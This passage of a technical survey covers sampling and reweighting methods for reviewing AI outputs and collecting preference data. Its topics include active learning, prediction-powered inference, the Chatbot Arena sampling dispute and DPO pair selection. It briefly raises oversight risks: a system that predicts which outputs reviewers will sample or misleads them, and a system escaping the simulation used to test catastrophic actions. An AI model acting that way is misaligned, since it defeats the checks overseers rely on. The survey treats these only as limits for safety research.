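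When there is some evidence about which outputs are likely to be failures, reviewers can label those more often and divide each loss by its labelling probability, as in IPS. Suppose a cheap classifier flags 5,000 of the million outputs. Reviewers label all of these and a random 5,000 of the rest, so each label from the rest counts 199 times. The accuracy depends on how many of the 100 failures the classifier flagged:

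| Failures flagged | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 99 | 14 |
| 90 | 44 |
| 0 | 141 |

Labelling the same number of outputs chosen uniformly at random gives 99, so a useless classifier makes the estimate worse. All of the error comes from the failures the classifier missed, because each one sampled adds 199 to the estimate.

The best labelling probability is proportional to the square root of an output's chance of being a failure, by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument used earlier for logging policies. With 10,000 labels and a classifier that flags 90 of the failures, this means labelling about 35% of the flagged outputs and 0.83% of the others. The standard error is then 37, compared with 44 when reviewers label every flagged output.

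### Importance-weighted active learning

Reviewers can also concentrate on cases where plausible models disagree. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* suggests asking a person when predictors give different answers. The system may not always have time to wait for the person's answer, so the proposal also includes searching in advance for likely future questions on which the predictors disagree.

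Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, combine disagreement with random draws. Some earlier active-learning methods could fail to find the best classifier even with unlimited labels, when no classifier in the class was perfect. In the importance-weighted method, the learner goes through a stream of unlabelled examples:

1. It calculates a labelling probability pₜ from the new example and everything it has seen so far.
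2. It flips a coin with that probability and asks for the label if the coin comes up heads.
3. It gives a labelled example the weight 1/pₜ.
4. It picks the classifier with the lowest weighted loss.

The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of each classifier's true loss. If pₜ never falls below some minimum pₘᵢₙ, the method converges to the best classifier in a finite class. Under the general bound, it needs at most 2/pₘᵢₙ² times as much data as ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as much when pₘᵢₙ is 0.1.

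A better rule for pₜ avoids both the minimum and the large factor. The learner keeps the classifiers whose weighted loss is close to the lowest so far, and sets pₜ to the largest difference in loss that any two of them could have on the new example. The weighted difference between two remaining classifiers on any example is then at most 1, even if pₜ is tiny. If they all make the same prediction, pₜ is zero, because the label couldn't help choose between them. But the sample can't always be used to evaluate a classifier from outside the original class, because pₜ may be zero on examples where that classifier predicts differently.

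How much labelling active learning can avoid depends on the problem. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that on some problems, any active learner that matches supervised learning must label a share of examples of the same order as the best achievable error rate. In an experiment on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, their method used less than a third of the labels and did about as well as a learner trained on all of them.

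They also tested a simpler version on standard datasets. It trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data, measured their disagreement on each later example, and kept pₜ at 0.1 or above.

| Dataset | Share labelled | Error, active | Error, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| letter | 75.0% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
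| yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

The errors were similar in most cases, but the reduction in labels ranged from less than 18% to 60%. The test sets for pima and yeast had only 230 and 500 examples, so even the three-point gain on pima may be due to chance.

The theory is still developing. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives new bounds for this method, where each label affects the chance of asking for later ones, so the examples are not independent.

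### Learning to avoid catastrophes

Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey apply reweighting to failures so harmful that even a tiny probability of one matters. In *Online Learning 2*, a learner chooses among K policies. Each policy i earns a reward of at most b on input x and has a catastrophic risk C(x, i). Its net payoff is the reward minus C(x, i)/τ, where τ is a very small risk tolerance. During an exploration phase, the learner may choose catastrophic actions and see their consequences, because these actions are simulated or sent only to human evaluators. It must then pick one policy for deployment.

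If the learner draws inputs from the same distribution as in deployment, the number of trials it needs grows with (b + 1/τ)². The model therefore also gives it a guess at each policy's risk distribution, meaning how inputs are distributed among the catastrophes that policy would cause. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", so that every input has at least 1/a of its true probability for some known a. The learner then proceeds as follows:

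1. It draws a test input from the guessed distribution and observes the policy's risk on it.
2. It multiplies the penalty C/τ by the input's probability in deployment divided by its probability under the guess. On average, this gives the policy's true expected penalty.
3. It caps the result at a(ε + b), where ε is the regret it will accept.

The cap doesn't interfere with the learner's choice of policy. By the grain-of-truth assumption, no reweighted penalty is more than *a* times the policy's expected penalty, so the cap can affect only policies whose expected penalty exceeds ε + b. These policies still have an average capped penalty of at least ε + b, so their payoff is −ε or lower. Under the model's assumptions, there is a policy with no catastrophic risk. That policy earns at least zero, so the learner can reject the ones the cap can affect.

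The number of trials now grows with (b + a(ε + b))², which doesn't contain τ. For b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 100 and a tolerance of one in a million, this is about 12,000 instead of a trillion, before multiplying by the factors common to both bounds. A commenter on the post says that the bound almost certainly doesn't need to be quadratic in a.

The follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, removes the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks. On each of T steps, the learner picks an action and randomly decides whether to check it. A checked action earns nothing but shows the learner its reward and risk, while an unchecked action takes effect without the learner observing either. The learner divides each observation by the probability of checking. It always checks actions whose risk is above a set level, so these never take effect.

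Both the regret and the number of checks are of order T^(5/6), again without τ. Ignoring constants, a million steps would include 100,000 checks, or one every ten steps on average. Halving that share would take 64 times as many steps. The post describes the bounds as very loose and gives something closer to T^(2/3) as the target.

The assumptions are more demanding than those of counterfactual oversight, because the check has to replace the action, whereas in counterfactual oversight the label can arrive after it. The learner needs estimates of risk that are never too low and whose total is too high by at most a constant factor. A safe option must also always exist, but as the post says, a self-driving car can't always avoid harm by stopping. According to the earlier post, finding a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and input may be very difficult, and the method fails if the system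 can escape the simulation.

### Combining a model judge with human labels

Developers of language models often have another model score the outputs, because this is cheap enough to do for all of them. Such a judge may be biased, but a random sample of human labels can correct it. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Let Z be the human score of an output and g the judge's score. With L labelled and U unlabelled outputs, the estimate of the average human score is

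(λ/U) Σ g (over unlabelled outputs) + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg) (over labelled outputs),

where λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. With λ = 1, it has the form of the doubly robust estimator, with the judge as the reward model. If the judge accepts 80% of the unlabelled outputs, and on 500 labelled ones it accepts 79% and people accept 73%, the estimate is 80 − 6 = 74%. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor.

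Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this method to compare machine-translation systems. They show that when unlabelled outputs far outnumber labelled ones, the best λ saves a share of the human labels equal to the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In their comparisons, these scores are the differences between two systems' scores on the same text. A correlation of 0.7 saves 49% of the labels, and one of 0.5 saves 25%. Even a negative correlation helps, because λ can be negative. They also found, across six datasets from an annual translation competition, that judging both systems on the same texts was generally more efficient than using different texts for each.

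For rare failures, a judge helps little if the human labels come from a uniform sample. In the example with a million outputs, a judge that flags 5,000 of them, including 90 of the 100 failures, has a squared correlation of 0.016 with the truth, so using it would reduce the number of labels needed by less than 2%. Using the same flags to decide which outputs to label cuts the variance by 86%.

Active statistical inference, introduced by Zrnic and Candès in 2024, uses the model in both ways. It is more likely to label an output when the model seems uncertain about it, and it divides the correction Z − g by the labelling probability. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes prediction-powered inference as essentially the same method with uniform sampling. Active inference can be much more precise when the uncertainty scores reflect the model's real errors. When they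 don't, some outputs with large errors get very small labelling probabilities, and the estimate can be noisier than with uniform sampling, as with the useless classifier above. The 2025 paper proposes estimating how good the scores are and choosing a mixture of uniform and active sampling accordingly.

Other researchers have changed how the method allocates labels. According to *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), one extension optimises the rate of human labelling instead of assuming a fixed budget, and another uses the confidence that a language model states in words. The correction works only if confidence guides a random draw. One strategy in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines language models as text annotators, has people label the texts with the lowest confidence. All other texts then have no chance of being labelled, so reweighting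 can't correct for the errors that the model made with high confidence.

Several recent experiments use few labels to estimate a language model's average performance on test questions. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks. A second model chose which examples to label. It could have as few as 7 billion parameters, which reduced the computation the method needed.

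*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to free-form answers. The method measures uncertainty by semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, not just wording. On Qwen and GPT models, its estimates were more accurate than those from uniform sampling and close to those from the theoretically best allocation. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works for models available only as a paid service.

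Confidence intervals need a separate check, because a few heavily weighted labels can make the usual normal approximation unreliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) therefore measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value for five sampling methods, including uniform sampling and prediction-powered inference. It used seven datasets, two of them collections of language-model benchmarks with about 2,200 test models each. Benchmarks like these have an answer key, and the tested models have no incentive tied to which questions are sampled. The experiments can therefore show how many labels a method saves, but they don't test oversight of a system that might predict which outputs will be sampled or mislead its reviewers.

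## Preference models fitted to randomly drawn pairs

The reviewers in the previous section judge one output at a time, so they all have to apply the same standard. Many developers instead show people two outputs and ask which is better. Zhao and Jun (2026) note in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that people usually find this easier and do it more reliably than giving absolute scores. However, the choice of which pairs to show can change which option a fitted model ranks first.

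### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each option a score r and assumes that option i beats option j with probability

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Options with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2.2 means winning 90%. To fit the scores, an analyst minimises the logistic loss over n judgements:

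loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser).

A judgement adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave the winner a 90% chance, and 2.3 if it gave the winner a 10% chance.

These formulas use only score differences, so the data can't determine the overall level of the scores. Analysts set this level by convention. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for example, sets one option's score to zero. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the fit. A response that scores 3 on one prompt may then be no better than a response that scores 1 on another, and the best response to a prompt may still be bad.

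Because each option has only one score, the win rates for some pairs also determine what the model predicts for others. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A's score is 4.4 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. Real preferences often don't follow this pattern. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) cites several older works in which such models fitted real comparisons poorly.

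### Borda scores

An option's Borda score is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn uniformly from the other options. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) ranks options by this score without assuming any formula for the win probabilities.

If the operators draw pairs uniformly at random, each option's opponents are a uniform random sample of the other options, so the share of comparisons it wins is an unbiased estimate of its Borda score. This holds even if the preferences are cyclic. With m comparisons per option, the standard error is at most 0.5/√m, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 comparisons.

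Counting wins was also several orders of magnitude faster than the alternative in the experiments of *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, and was less affected by various kinds of noise. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) extends the method to rankings of several options at once. In its simulations, counting was competitive with a method based on a parametric model, particularly when there were many observations or when real data may not have fitted the model.

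### Three options, two rankings

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The Borda scores are:

- A: (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65
- B: (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.50
- C: (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these preferences. The scores can only approximate them, and the best fit depends on how often each pair appears. The table shows the best fit with unlimited data, first when all three pairs are equally common and then when 90% of the comparisons are between A and C and the other two pairs make up 5% each.

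| | True rate | Fit to equal pairs | Fit to 90% A–C pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 60% | 46% |
| B beats C | 90% | 60% | 46% |
| A beats C | 40% | 70% | 42% |
| Ranking | | A, B, C | C, B, A |

The second fit reverses the whole ranking, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the other two pairs are equally common, C ranks above A once A–C pairs make up more than two thirds of the data. The problem is also hard to notice, because the second fit is only two points off on the pair that supplies 90% of the data, and its 44-point errors are on the rare pairs.

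When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted model always ranks the options in the same order as their Borda scores. At the minimum of the loss, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Because the pairs are equally frequent, an option with a higher fitted score also has more predicted wins, so the fitted scores put the options in the same order as their actual wins, which is the Borda order.

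If the operators recorded how often they drew each pair, they can correct the second fit by weighting each judgement by the inverse of its pair's frequency. Each A–C judgement then gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and each of the others gets 1/0.05 = 20. On average, this gives the same fit as drawing all pairs equally often. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the scores would converge to the same values without weights, provided the comparisons connected all the options.

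Drawing pairs uniformly does not determine which options belong in the pool, and that choice can change the ranking. If someone adds an exact copy of C to the example, A's Borda score falls to 0.57 because A is now compared with two options that usually beat it. B's score rises to 0.63, which puts B first. No ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, since most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

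### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by this kind of comparison. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Between April 2023 and January 2024, Chiang and colleagues collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

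Fifty models make 1,225 pairs. If the site had drawn these uniformly, each would have had about 200 votes, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points for its win rate. The site instead concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the winner is less certain. Chiang and colleagues then proposed a rule that draws each pair with probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

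where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is its estimated variance. The expression measures how much one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. For two pairs with the same v, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as one with 1,000.

To correct for unequal sampling, they divide each vote's loss by the probability of drawing that pair, as in the three-option example. This estimates the best Bradley-Terry fit to uniformly drawn pairs, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. Their confidence interval formula also remains valid in large samples when the Bradley-Terry model is false. The same weights give unbiased estimates of every pair's win rate, and averaging a model's win rates over its opponents gives its Borda score.

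### The dispute over unequal sampling

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes on 243 models. Several of them work for Cohere, which had submitted models to the site and noticed that one seemed to appear less often than its competitors. The largest share of a single day's comparisons that any one model took part in was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The researchers found no evidence that the site used its published sampling rule.

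These figures come from about 5,800 comparisons collected over three months, or about 64 a day if collection was even. At that sample size, a model with a constant rate of 20% would probably exceed 30% on a day or two by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. It also objected that its critics put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with openly available weights, for a total of 38.6%.

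Unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores if the operators weight the votes correctly. But it makes the scores of rarely shown models less precise and gives some companies more data. A provider that serves its own model sees every prompt the site sends to that model. When Singh and colleagues replaced 70% of a small model's fine-tuning data with data from the site, its win rate on a test made from the site's prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators replied that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so it can't show what would happen to the live ranking.

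Inverse weighting also can't fill in missing votes. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model retired early has few votes on the newer mix of prompts, so its score mostly reflects the older mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

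If retirements split the models into two groups that are never compared with each other, the votes can't determine how the groups rank against each other. The same problem arises if one group wins every comparison with the other, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. Singh and colleagues show by simulation that sparse comparisons can produce wrong rankings, but they don't show that the site's own comparisons were split this way.

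Another complaint was that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much chance could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. The confidence intervals overlap, as the operators pointed out, but a company that can pick the higher score still benefits from the noise. With margins of error of about 20 points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. The operators estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive.

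LMArena's operators promised to mark retired models and, if a model had been tested extensively in private, to label its score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. Their September 2025 policy refers to a public list of retired models. Under that policy, a model's chance of appearing rises with its score and with the uncertainty about that score. The operators now call themselves Arena, and by April 2026 their policy described sampling as "typically uniform", with increases for new or leading models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) also reports that the site changes its sampling weights as models are added and removed.

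With coverage and correct probabilities, reweighting makes the estimated win rates exactly unbiased, but not the fitted scores. The scores approach their target as votes accumulate, and that target still depends on which models are in the pool and what people ask them. Both policies overstate this when they say that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site sets the sampling probabilities.

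### Pairs from a model's own responses

A developer training a language model can't draw uniformly from all possible responses the way a website can draw uniformly from 50 models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^500 texts of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Developers therefore compare responses written by language models. According to Zhao and Jun, the two responses in a pair typically come from the same model under different settings or from two different models.

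How often each pair appears then depends on how often the model gives each response. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 45% of the time, C 45% of the time and B 10% of the time, and people have the same preferences as in the three-option example. If the developers draw two responses at a time and discard identical pairs, 69% of the remaining pairs compare A with C, which is just enough for the fitted preference model to rank C above A.

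In principle, the developers could use inverse weighting, because they can compute the probability of any text a language model writes. But if each of 100 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole response's probability would be about 10^−30, and a single judgement could outweigh all the others. A more practical target is a response's win rate against a fresh draw from the model. Random draws estimate this rate without bias, but it compares the response with the model's usual output, not with all possible responses.

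These draws rarely include unusual responses. If a model produces a certain kind of response once in a million draws, a dataset of 100,000 pairs has an 18% chance of containing at least one example. Without an example, the preference model's score for such responses depends on what it has learned from other texts, which can cause the error-regret mismatch described earlier.

### An error bound for fitted preferences

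Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse how far a preference model can generalise from the pairs people have judged. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, and that judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let D be the error in the predicted difference between two responses' rewards. When the data determine all the weights, their bound for the standard fit to n judgements is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

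√(average of D² over the judged pairs) ≤ C · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ).

Here C is a constant and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed range of rewards. The slope is 0.25 when two responses are equally good but only 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time. Nearly certain outcomes give little information about the size of the gap in reward, so allowing gaps that large multiplies the number of judgements the bound requires by about 7.7.

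The bound covers average error on pairs like those in the data. For other responses, the bound must be multiplied by a coverage factor, which grows when the features that distinguish those responses rarely differ within a judged pair. Suppose one feature, such as whether a response cites a source, varies independently of the others and differs in only one pair in 10,000. The factor for that feature is √10,000 = 100. If the feature never differs, it cancels out of every comparison and the data contain no information about its weight.

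When each option has its own score and shares no features with the others, the factor depends on the network of comparisons, and the bound requires this network to be connected. Uniform pairs then give the best worst-case coverage, because each judgement adds the same total information and uniform pairs spread it evenly over all the ways the scores can differ. If the Bradley-Terry model held for three options, a log with 90% A–C pairs would need 6.7 times as many judgements as a uniform one for the same guarantee on how B compares with the average of A and C.

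A reward model with low average error doesn't ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the action with the highest fitted score has an expected reward at least 0.1 below that of the best action, however many judgements are collected. This can happen when some actions appear very rarely. An action that appears once and happens to win gets a high score, and a policy that maximizes the score will choose it.

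Their remedy is pessimism, judging each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. In the same four-action problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They see this as a reason for the usual RLHF penalty on moving far from the original model, since that model mostly writes the kinds of responses people have judged. However, Fluri and colleagues show that such a penalty does not always prevent high regret.

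Zhu and colleagues also consider people who rank several responses at once. Developers often split a ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. This converges to the right weights, but fitting a model of the whole ranking makes better use of large datasets.

### Uniform and mixed samplers for DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate preference model. It uses β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score of response y, where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π₀. It minimises the logistic loss on these scores. In online DPO, developers generate new pairs as the model changes.

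Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how the choice of pairs affects the speed of this training. In their main analysis, there is a finite set of responses with rewards between 0 and 1, each response has its own parameter, and the training algorithm knows the exact gradient, as if it had unlimited judgements. They bound the largest error in any reward difference after T steps:

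| Sampler | Bound after T steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.07 |
| Mixed, using the current model's scores | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 0.0000002 |
| Mixed, using the true rewards | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 0.0000000005 |

The uniform sampler would need 29 steps to match the second row. The slow convergence isn't just a weakness of the proof, because Shi and colleagues give an example with three responses, worth 0, 1/3 and 1, where the error under uniform sampling can shrink by at most a constant factor per step once it is small.

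The difference comes from the slope of the logistic curve. Close to the solution, the error on each pair shrinks at a rate proportional to the pair's frequency times the slope at its reward difference. The slope is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.197 when the rewards differ by 1. Under uniform sampling, the error therefore shrinks faster for pairs whose responses are similar in quality, and no single step size removes all the errors at once.

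The mixed samplers draw each pair in proportion to 1/slope, which makes the speeds equal. For a reward difference of g, this is

1/slope = 2 + e^g + e^−g.

The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs, and the other two terms to pairs in which one draw favours high-reward responses and the other favours low-reward ones. With the right step size, one step then cancels the error except for a remainder proportional to the square of the error. The true rewards are unknown, so the practical version uses the current model's scores instead.

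The mixed sampler that uses the true rewards is still close to uniform. The formula gives 5.09 at g = 1 and 4 at g = 0, so no pair appears more than 27% more often than another. The sampler's advantage comes from the exact cancellation, which requires an accurate gradient. Shi and colleagues prove that when the gradient is noisy, the mixed samplers reach an error of at most 14 times the noise level, with an extra rule for discarding some pairs in the practical version. They don't prove a corresponding bound for the uniform sampler, or that it must do worse. The theorems therefore show that uniform pairs can require more training steps, but they don't show that uniform pairs require more human judgements.

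Shi and colleagues also use "uniform" more loosely when they apply the theory to language models. They count sampling as uniform if both responses come from the reference model, or both from the current model, even though the model doesn't give every response equal probability. Their practical method combines such pairs with pairs from two different mixtures of the current and reference models. It did somewhat better than the existing methods in experiments on two datasets, though the same reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the results.

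They also prove that DPO's value falls short of the best policy's under the same penalty by at most the average error on pairs with one response from that best policy and one from the current model. Errors on good responses that the reference model seldom writes can therefore matter a lot, while errors on gibberish hardly matter. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy may produce a response up to e^10 (about 22,000) times as often as the reference model. A response that the reference model gives once in a million draws could make up 2% of the best policy's output. Drawing new pairs from the current model helps only once training has made such responses more likely.

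## Experiments comparing random with selected preference queries

A developer collecting 20,000 human comparisons can draw the pairs of responses at random or choose pairs that seem likely to be more informative for training a preference model, which is called active preference learning. In most of these experiments, a random pair is two responses drawn uniformly from a small set that language models have already written for the same prompt.

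*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2024 paper by Dwaracherla and colleagues with showing that choosing response pairs by uncertainty can significantly improve reward models. The 2024 work trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged. According to Asghari and colleagues, studies before theirs reported two- to fivefold gains in label efficiency.

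### Prompts that random sampling misses

Developers choose prompts as well as responses, and most draw the prompts uniformly from a pool. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that uniform sampling can leave a policy with a large error on some prompt. Their example has N prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features. On all but one prompt, the two responses differ only in the first feature. On the remaining prompt, the better response scores lower on the first feature and higher on the second. The better response's reward is higher by ln(N − 1) on every prompt.

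With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample misses the one odd prompt and that every label favours the better response. The standard fit, with a limit on the size of the weights, then puts all the weight on the first feature. As a result, it picks the worse response on the odd prompt, where the better one would win 99.99% of comparisons.

This result measures regret on the worst prompt. Averaged over the 10,000 prompts, the regret is only 0.0009, although the better response is better by 9.2 on each. The proof also requires the number of labels to be far smaller than the number of prompts, and its probability bound falls to zero at 5,000 labels. The theorem therefore matters most when errors on rare prompts are serious.

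Their own method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), repeats these steps:

1. For every prompt, find the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain, given the labels so far.
2. Ask for a label on the most uncertain of these pairs.
3. Refit the weights.

In the example, a label on an ordinary prompt reduces uncertainty only about the first feature, so APO selects the odd prompt by its second label. One correct label there fixes the ranking. Das and colleagues prove that APO's regret on the worst prompt is of order 1/√T after T labels if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also report significant improvements over uniform sampling with GPT-2 on film reviews and with Gemma 2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

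### Pairs whose winner is unclear

APO can spend labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 5 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is more uncertain, but only the second leaves any doubt about which response is better. The greedy method of Zhao and Jun takes this into account:

1. Estimate the reward difference for each pair, with a confidence interval.
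2. Subtract the size of the estimated difference from half the width of the interval.
3. Label the pair with the highest result.

The two pairs score −3 and 0.3, so the method labels the second.

The greedy method can need far fewer labels than APO when a few pairs are much closer in reward than the rest. Suppose one of d unrelated pairs has a reward difference of ε and the others have a difference of 1. To find every winner, APO needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it spreads them almost evenly, as random draws would. The greedy method needs only about d + 1/ε². For 15 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,500 labels for APO and 115 for the greedy method, ignoring constants and logarithms.

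Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on the Anthropic dataset of recorded human choices. They fitted a linear reward model to the output of a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and revealed the labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, models fitted with the greedy method predicted held-out choices more accurately than those fitted with random sampling, APO or three other rules. Zhao and Jun then used the fitted models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models rated the greedy method's picks above those of all five alternatives, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

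One of the alternatives, uncertainty sampling, always labels the pair with the smallest estimated difference. On the Anthropic data it started slowly and caught up later. It did much worse on artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 close ones, where the close pairs had most of their features in common. Its labels were concentrated on the close pairs and provided little information about the other features. Even after 20,000 labels, it identified the winner with confidence for fewer pairs than any other method, including random sampling.

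### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, report larger savings from a system that keeps updating both the reward model and the language model. It handles each prompt as follows:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one large reward model, predicts the winner of each pair.
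3. The system selects the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. A labeller chooses the better response.

The system updates both models after every 64 prompts.

One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection can waste labels on pairs like the first.

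The experiments used a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system reached the win rate that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000.

Selection accounts for only part of this saving. Ordinary RLHF collected all its pairs from the original language model before training. The new system collects them from the model as it improves, and adds a small constant to the training signal to prevent a collapse that is common in online RLHF. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that chose two of the 16 responses at random for labelling. This version also did much better than ordinary RLHF, and selecting pairs by uncertainty improved the results further.

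They also project that a million labels would match the performance ordinary RLHF reaches with a billion. This projection extrapolates the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. The same simulated labeller also scored the final models, so the win rates do not show whether people would agree with its judgments.

### Uncertain pairs or unequal pairs

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs with eight other ways of building a preference dataset. For each prompt in the public UltraFeedback collection, 30 open-weight models wrote a response. An ensemble then predicted upper and lower limits for each response's reward, and a selection rule used these predictions to pick two responses. A large language model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with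 the higher average became the preferred response. After each batch, the researchers trained the ensemble on the new labels.

They used each finished dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model in two ways, with DPO and as a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for reward models.

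| Rule | Pair it selects | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | the pair with the most uncertain winner | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | the best response under each of two plausible sets of rewards | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | a response that is probably strong, and its closest rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | the best response under one plausible set of rewards and the worst under another | 12.7 | 31.2 |
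| DeltaUCB | the pair that could plausibly be the most one-sided | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | the best and worst of all 30, after judging every one | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | responses from a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise. By this standard, random pairs beat InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB for DPO. For reward models, they beat DTS and MaxMinLCB and tied with InfoMax.

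DTS and MaxMinLCB were designed to find the best response, so they often compare two good ones, and DPO learns little from such pairs. The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs with a large difference in quality. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either rule than with 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's lead over random pairs in the table comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers.

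Active selection saved less data for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without it. Melikidze and colleagues think diversity matters more than quality gaps for this task, which would explain why random pairs did well. Random pairs also did well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only in large datasets.

InfoMax did worse than random choice for DPO, even though it is very similar to the rule that worked for Asghari and colleagues. This may be because the two experiments used the labels differently. DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, while the DeepMind system uses them to train a reward model, which then supplies the signal for the language model. The DeepMind system also trains the language model on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, which need no labels. It can therefore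 collect labels for uncertain pairs and still train the language model on pairs with a large difference in quality.

### Where random pairs held their own

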